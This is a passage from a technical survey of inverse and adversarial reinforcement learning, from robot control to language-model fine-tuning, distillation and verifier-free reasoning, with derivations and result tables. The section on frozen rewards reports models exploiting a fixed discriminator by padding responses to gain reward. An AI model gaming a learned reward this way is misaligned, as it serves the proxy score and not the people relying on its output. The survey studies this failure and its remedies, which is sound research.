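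PIRO puts the trust region on the reward. Let $\ell(\theta)$ be the log-likelihood of the expert's actions, and let $\ell_{\text{old}}(\theta)$ be the same quantity computed as an imitation gap with the previous policy held fixed. If $\epsilon$ is the largest change in the reward of any state-action pair, Chen and colleagues prove that

$$\ell(\theta_{\text{new}})\ge\ell_{\text{old}}(\theta_{\text{new}})-C\epsilon.$$

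Choosing the reward that maximises the right-hand side can never lower the likelihood, provided that the policy for each reward is exactly optimal.

The procedure that this guarantee supports would never change the reward. Changing the reward by at most $\epsilon$ can raise $\ell_{\text{old}}$ by no more than $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, but $C$ is at least $2|\mathcal A|/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions. With two actions and $\gamma=0.9$, the gain is at most $20\epsilon$ and the penalty at least $400\epsilon$. The right-hand side is therefore always largest at the current reward. A penalty that grew with the square of the change would allow small steps. Chen and colleagues recognise that $C$ is too large to use, and their practical algorithm replaces it with a coefficient that rises when the reward has changed by more than a target amount and falls when it has changed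 by less.

This version, which has no guarantee, performed well. The table gives average returns over five runs with one demonstration.

| Task | GAIL | IQ-Learn | f-IRL | Maximum likelihood | PIRO | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 997 | 3590 | 980 | 5383 | 5967 | 5926 |
| Humanoid | 508 | 1848 | 470 | 5573 | 5955 | 5501 |
| Walker | 4158 | 3023 | 244 | 4795 | 5644 | 5525 |
| Hopper | 3536 | 3425 | 362 | 3316 | 3362 | 3633 |
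| HalfCheetah | 1299 | 3826 | −1 | 11873 | 12587 | 12266 |

PIRO also led on three mazes for a four-legged robot, although it scored below the expert on all three. It takes 96 to 178 seconds per iteration, compared with 3 to 14 for GAIL.

Some of its competitors scored far higher in other papers. On Humanoid, IQ-Learn scored 1,848 in Chen and colleagues' experiments, compared with 5,227 in its own paper, and f-IRL scored 470, compared with 5,244 in Zeng and colleagues' experiments. Chen and colleagues gave every method the same batch size and number of training steps, which may have suited some methods badly. The comparison with the maximum-likelihood method is more informative, because that method scored about as well on Humanoid as it had in its original paper.

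Mirror-descent AIRL also limits each change, but by moving the target. It fits the reward to a series of intermediate policies between the learner and the estimated expert, so an error in that estimate has less effect in any one round. In the two-action example, suppose KL divergence measures the distance and each step goes halfway. If the learner starts by picking each action half the time, its first target has log-odds of $\frac12\ln4$, or a two-thirds chance of picking A.

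### Learning a reward offline

*BiCQL-ML* (Park, 2025) learns a reward without a simulator or a policy. It alternates between fitting $Q$ to the current reward and updating the reward. To fit $Q$, it uses *conservative Q-learning*, which adds a penalty of $\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}-Q(s,a)$ for each recorded action to prevent inflated values for actions missing from the data.

Park intended the reward to maximise the likelihood of the expert's actions, but with $Q$ held fixed that likelihood doesn't depend on the reward, so its gradient is zero. The algorithm instead trains the reward to match $Q(s,a)-\gamma V(s')$, the implied reward from IQ-Learn. If $Q$ fitted the current reward exactly, this step would change nothing. All the learning therefore comes from the conservative penalty, which is the cloning loss $-\log\pi_Q(a\mid s)$. In the two-action example, the penalty raises the reward for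 A in proportion to $0.8-p$, where $p$ is the learner's probability of picking A, and learning stops at the usual log-odds of $\ln4$. If the dataset also contained poor behaviour, the penalty would favour those actions too.

Park's convergence proof assumes that each full round brings any two candidate rewards closer together. This assumption fails if the reward is unrestricted, because adding 1 to a reward everywhere also adds 1 to its updated version, so the original and shifted rewards stay equally far apart. The proof therefore applies only if the reward class excludes such shifts.

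With one demonstration, BiCQL-ML outperformed cloning, *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* and ValueDICE on three of four robot tasks, while ValueDICE was slightly ahead on the fourth, HalfCheetah. Park got these scores by training a new policy on each finished reward with soft actor-critic and counting the environment steps it used, so only the reward learning was offline. The dynamics were the same when learning the reward and when using it. A reward fitted to $Q(s,a)-\gamma V(s')$ has the same shaping ambiguity as IQ-Learn's, so good scores in the original environment are no evidence that it would transfer to different dynamics.

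## Adversarial and inverse reinforcement learning for language models

A language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, which makes writing a Markov decision process. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the current state with that token appended. Developers usually teach a model a new task by *supervised fine-tuning*, which raises the probability of each token in a set of example responses. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) points out that this is behavioural cloning.

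### What is easier with text

Transitions in text generation are never random, so the trajectory model that failed on RiskyPath is exact. The learner also has a perfect simulator, although generating samples takes a lot of computation. The reward is easier to identify too. Without discounting, a soft-optimal model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$ a probability proportional to $e^{R(x,y)}$, so the expert's probabilities determine the total reward $R$ up to a constant for each prompt. They don't determine how the total divides among the tokens, and most recent methods avoid that question by scoring whole responses.

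Two difficulties remain. The reward still changes while the policy trains, and the policy can still exploit the discriminator's errors.

The case for interaction is also weaker for language models than in robotics. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) favours inverse reinforcement learning partly because cloning's error bound grows with the square of the task's length, but Foster and colleagues' newer bound weakens that argument. Wulfmeier and colleagues add that a model that can only append text cannot undo a mistake, so it gains less from practising how to recover.

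### Fine-tuning with a penalty on the implied reward

Wulfmeier and colleagues rewrite IQ-Learn as fine-tuning plus one extra term:

$$\mathbb E_{\pi_E}\Big[-\log\pi(a\mid s)+\lambda\big(V(s)+\log\pi(a\mid s)-\gamma V(s')\big)^2\Big].$$

The squared quantity is the reward that the model implies, and $\lambda=0$ gives ordinary fine-tuning. Training needs only the recorded text, because the next state is always known.

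Any benefit from the penalty must come from the way a network shares its weights between states. Adding a constant to the network's outputs in one state changes $V(s)$ but not the policy. If each prompt has one recorded response, a large enough table could therefore make every implied reward on the data zero without changing the policy.

The experiments covered summarisation, translation and arithmetic word problems, with models of 250 million to 3 billion parameters. The penalty improved task performance slightly and increased the variety of the outputs more clearly. GAIL was harder to use because it had to start from a fine-tuned checkpoint on the T5 models and was very difficult to stabilise on PaLM2.

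### Learning a reward from fine-tuning data

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, use the bilevel form of maximum likelihood, but replace the inner problem's entropy bonus with a penalty of $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the policy to a fixed reference model. They prove that this is equivalent to a min-max problem,

$$\max_\theta\min_\pi\;\mathbb E\Big[\tfrac1\beta\big(r_\theta(x,y)-r_\theta(x,\tilde y)\big)\Big]+\mathbb E_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big],$$

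where $y$ is an example response and $\tilde y$ is the model's own. As before, the implicit term vanishes.

They illustrate the benefit with one prompt, three possible answers and a single demonstration. Fine-tuning puts all the probability on the demonstrated answer. If rewards must lie between 0 and $R$ and the reference model is uniform, their method gives that answer a probability of $e^{R/\beta}/(2+e^{R/\beta})$, or 79% when $R/\beta=2$. Without the cap on rewards, the demonstrated answer's reward would grow forever and its probability would approach 1, as in fine-tuning.

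In a more realistic test, they trained only on the preferred responses from a dataset of ranked pairs. On held-out pairs, fine-tuning gave the rejected response a higher probability than the preferred one, while their methods did the opposite. The average score on a public leaderboard rose from 59.47% to 61.03%.

A second version has no separate reward network, because the soft-optimal policy determines the reward as $r=\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant. It trains the model to assign higher reward to the examples than to text generated by its earlier versions. Li and colleagues note that this is closely related to SPIN, the method of *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024), which has a different derivation. They prove that their version converges to a stationary point.

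*From Data to Rewards* (Benechehab, Singer et al., 2025) extends the bilevel view to generative models in general. Its reward compares a generated output $\hat y$ with the recorded output $y$. For a single Gaussian variable with reward $-u(\hat y-y)^2$ and entropy weight $\lambda$, the inner problem produces outputs with variance $\lambda/(2u)$. Matching data of variance $\sigma^2$ therefore requires $u=\lambda/(2\sigma^2)$, so the penalty must be weaker for noisier data. With this reward, the inner problem minimises reverse KL. In fitting models of a simulated robot's motion, direct maximum likelihood achieved a better likelihood, but the bilevel method had a lower squared error. The paper leaves language models to future work, and squared distance has no obvious equivalent for text.

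### Imitating a model that can only be queried

*Distillation* trains a small student model to imitate a larger teacher. If the teacher is proprietary, often only its text is available, not its token probabilities. *SODA* (2026) describes fine-tuning on the teacher's responses as the standard approach in that case.

In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) instead train a discriminator to score the teacher's response to each prompt above the student's. Their method, *generative adversarial distillation* (GAD), trains the student on these scores with GRPO. This reinforcement-learning algorithm samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each response's score, and divides by the group's standard deviation. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) identifies this conversion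 of scores into training signals as the main remaining difficulty. The student maximises its score rather than the discriminator's loss, so GAD is in practice a general-sum game, although Ye and colleagues describe it as a min-max game.

*Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) proves that the optimal discriminator's score in GAD is the log of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's, plus a constant for each prompt. This is AIRL's reward, so GAD reduces reverse KL when its discriminator is optimal.

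The score is sensitive to the current student's choices. If the teacher picks A 80% of the time and the student 20%, the gap between the scores of A and B is $\log16\approx2.77$. Ma and colleagues draw half of each discriminator batch from stored responses. If the student had picked A half the time in those responses, the gap would fall to 2.01. GRPO's rescaling would cancel this change if A and B were the only responses, but with more responses the relative spacing of the scores changes too. Stored responses also cause a lag, because they would leave a gap of 0.77 even once the student matched the teacher, pushing the student too far towards A. The pool covers only about 16 steps, which limits this problem.

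The table shows Ma and colleagues' results for a student with 7 billion parameters and GPT-5 Chat as the teacher. Scores are averages over four sets of prompts, and a score of 50 means the judge rated the student's answers as highly as the reference answers.

| Judge | Original student | Fine-tuning | GAD | GAD with stored responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 48.1 | 48.2 | 48.7 | 49.9 |
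| Qwen3.5-27B | 41.5 | 42.5 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 42.4 | 43.2 | 45.1 | 47.0 |

GAD's lead over fine-tuning ranges from 0.1 to 1.9 points depending on the judge. Stored responses helped under all three judges, with the same amount of discriminator training.

### Frozen rewards and shortcuts

Developers who learn a reward from human preferences usually fit it once and then hold it fixed while the policy trains. When Ye and colleagues held their discriminator fixed in the same way, the student was exploiting it after about 300 steps with responses of up to 1,300 tokens. They saw no such exploitation over thousands of steps when they kept updating the discriminator.

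*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) examines the same failure with a discriminator simple enough to inspect. The discriminator uses eight features of a response, including its length, its topics, and another model's ratings of its helpfulness and harmlessness. The demonstrations were GPT-5.1's answers to adults and children. A judge model compared each trained model with the original 3-billion-parameter model, and the table gives the share of comparisons the trained model won, excluding ties.

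| Training | With length as a feature | Without length |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, then a frozen reward | 58.1% | 83.7% |
| Fine-tuning, then a reward refitted during training | 85.8% | 84.6% |

Fine-tuning alone had a 79.0% win rate. The frozen discriminator gave longer responses higher scores, and average length rose from 574 to 1,480 tokens. Refitting the discriminator kept the average near 648. But removing length from the features also prevented most of the damage, so choosing features well can provide much of the benefit of refitting.

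Refitting doesn't remove every shortcut. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, found that a discriminator given whole stories relied on their length, which made the length of the model's stories fluctuate widely. Training was steadier when the discriminator was given summaries of plot, style and tone instead.

### Learning to reason without a verifier

Models often learn to reason by reinforcement learning with a *verifier*, a program that checks the final answer. Many tasks have good example answers but no verifier. Fine-tuning on the answers doesn't teach the reasoning. Computing the exact likelihood of an answer is intractable because it requires summing over every line of reasoning that could lead to it.

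Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, avoid this sum by learning a reward for the answer alone. They begin with maximum-likelihood inverse reinforcement learning and use a *critic* that labels each answer "expert" or "policy". If $r(a)$ is its probability of saying "expert", its average accuracy is

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\big(\mathbb E_{\pi_E}[r]-\mathbb E_\pi[r]\big).$$

Training the critic for accuracy therefore maximises the imitation gap over rewards between 0 and 1. This is the apprenticeship-learning objective, and the largest possible gap is the total variation distance between the two distributions of answers.

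In the final method, *RARO*, the critic instead reasons before it decides, sees an expert answer and a policy answer side by side, and may declare a tie. In the best setting for one maths dataset, the reward for a tie was 0.55 for the critic and 0.6 for the policy, while a decisive verdict gave 1 to one side and 0 to the other. A critic that guesses averages a reward of 0.5, so it does better to declare a tie. The two rewards add up to more than 1 for a tie but exactly 1 for a decisive verdict, so the game is general-sum.

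*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler design called *RAL*. A separate judge model, which is not given the reasoning, estimates the probability $D$ that an answer is a reference answer. The policy receives $D$ as its reward. In the table, the Countdown task is to combine given numbers to reach a target, and the chemistry task is to convert a molecule's text code into its formula.

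| Task (method) | Fine-tuning | Learned critic | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (RARO) | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, 7B model (RARO) | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Four-digit multiplication (RAL) | 0.5% | 94.9% | 93.8% |
| Countdown in code (RAL) | 44.9% | 87.8% | 85.8% |
| Chemical formulas (RAL) | 94.5% | 81.6% | 67.9% |

Learned critics can replace a verifier on some tasks. One possible advantage is that they give partial credit. If every sampled answer is wrong, a verifier gives them all the same reward, so GRPO has nothing to learn from, but a critic can score the closer ones higher. Fine-tuning still worked best for chemical formulas, apparently because the task needs little explicit reasoning.

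Damani and colleagues had less success without a verifier. In their bug-fixing experiment, the discriminator's reward alone taught the model to make small edits, as human programmers do, but not to fix more bugs. Multiplying this reward by a verifier's verdict raised accuracy from 50% to 65% and kept the edits small. They too use $D$ as the reward, which corresponds to the bounded $\chi^2$ divergence of LS-IQ when the discriminator is optimal.

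The judge's capability may explain much of the disagreement. In the coding version of Countdown, Bou and colleagues reached 71.8% with a 1.7-billion-parameter judge and 87.8% with a 32-billion-parameter one. RARO's accuracy also depends on its critic. On DeepMath with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it fell from 41.3% to 35.9% without the critic's reasoning, and to 35.4% when the critic trained only on recent answers. Fine-tuning reached 35.7%.

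Bou and colleagues also tried a task with no verifier, in which a model wrote abstracts for US medical research grants from the grants' titles. Biomedical scientists who saw a real and a generated abstract mistook the real one for the fake 55% of the time, compared with 44% before training. Five judge models made the same mistake only 35% of the time. The generated abstracts described invented findings, so these rates measure resemblance to real abstracts, not scientific merit.

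### Rewards after training, and the cost of the gains

Some learned rewards remain useful for choosing among a model's answers. Cai and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each DeepMath problem and used the trained critic to select one by knockout, which raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 41.3% to 53.6%. Wiliński and colleagues saw a smaller benefit. The response their discriminator scored highest out of 16 beat a random one in 58.2% of decided comparisons, even though the discriminator distinguished demonstrations from model responses well. Wulfmeier and colleagues used a version of IQ-Learn that also trains on the model's own text. The resulting rewards had a rank correlation of 0.64 with a standard measure of summary quality, but only 0.17 with correctness on arithmetic problems.

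Selecting among responses is an easier test of a reward than training on it, because the policy doesn't adapt to the reward. The failures of frozen discriminators suggest that a reward can rank existing responses well and still be unsafe to optimise.

Few of the gains over fine-tuning were measured at equal compute. For the largest T5 model, Wulfmeier and colleagues measured 1.0 seconds per update for fine-tuning, 1.4 for offline IQ-Learn and 3.2 for GAIL with sampling. Cai and colleagues matched sampling budgets where they could, but fine-tuning uses no samples. Bou and colleagues ran RAL for longer than the verifier baselines, and it needed about 3,000 steps to catch up on multiplication and 4,000 to pull ahead on Countdown. They trained the fine-tuned models until those models stopped improving, so more steps alone would probably not have closed the gaps between them and RAL.

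The extra computation is mainly in training, since the finished model runs without the discriminator. In Ye and colleagues' tests on chat prompts, a 7-billion-parameter student trained with GAD scored 50.8, about the same as a fine-tuned student twice its size, which scored 50.6.
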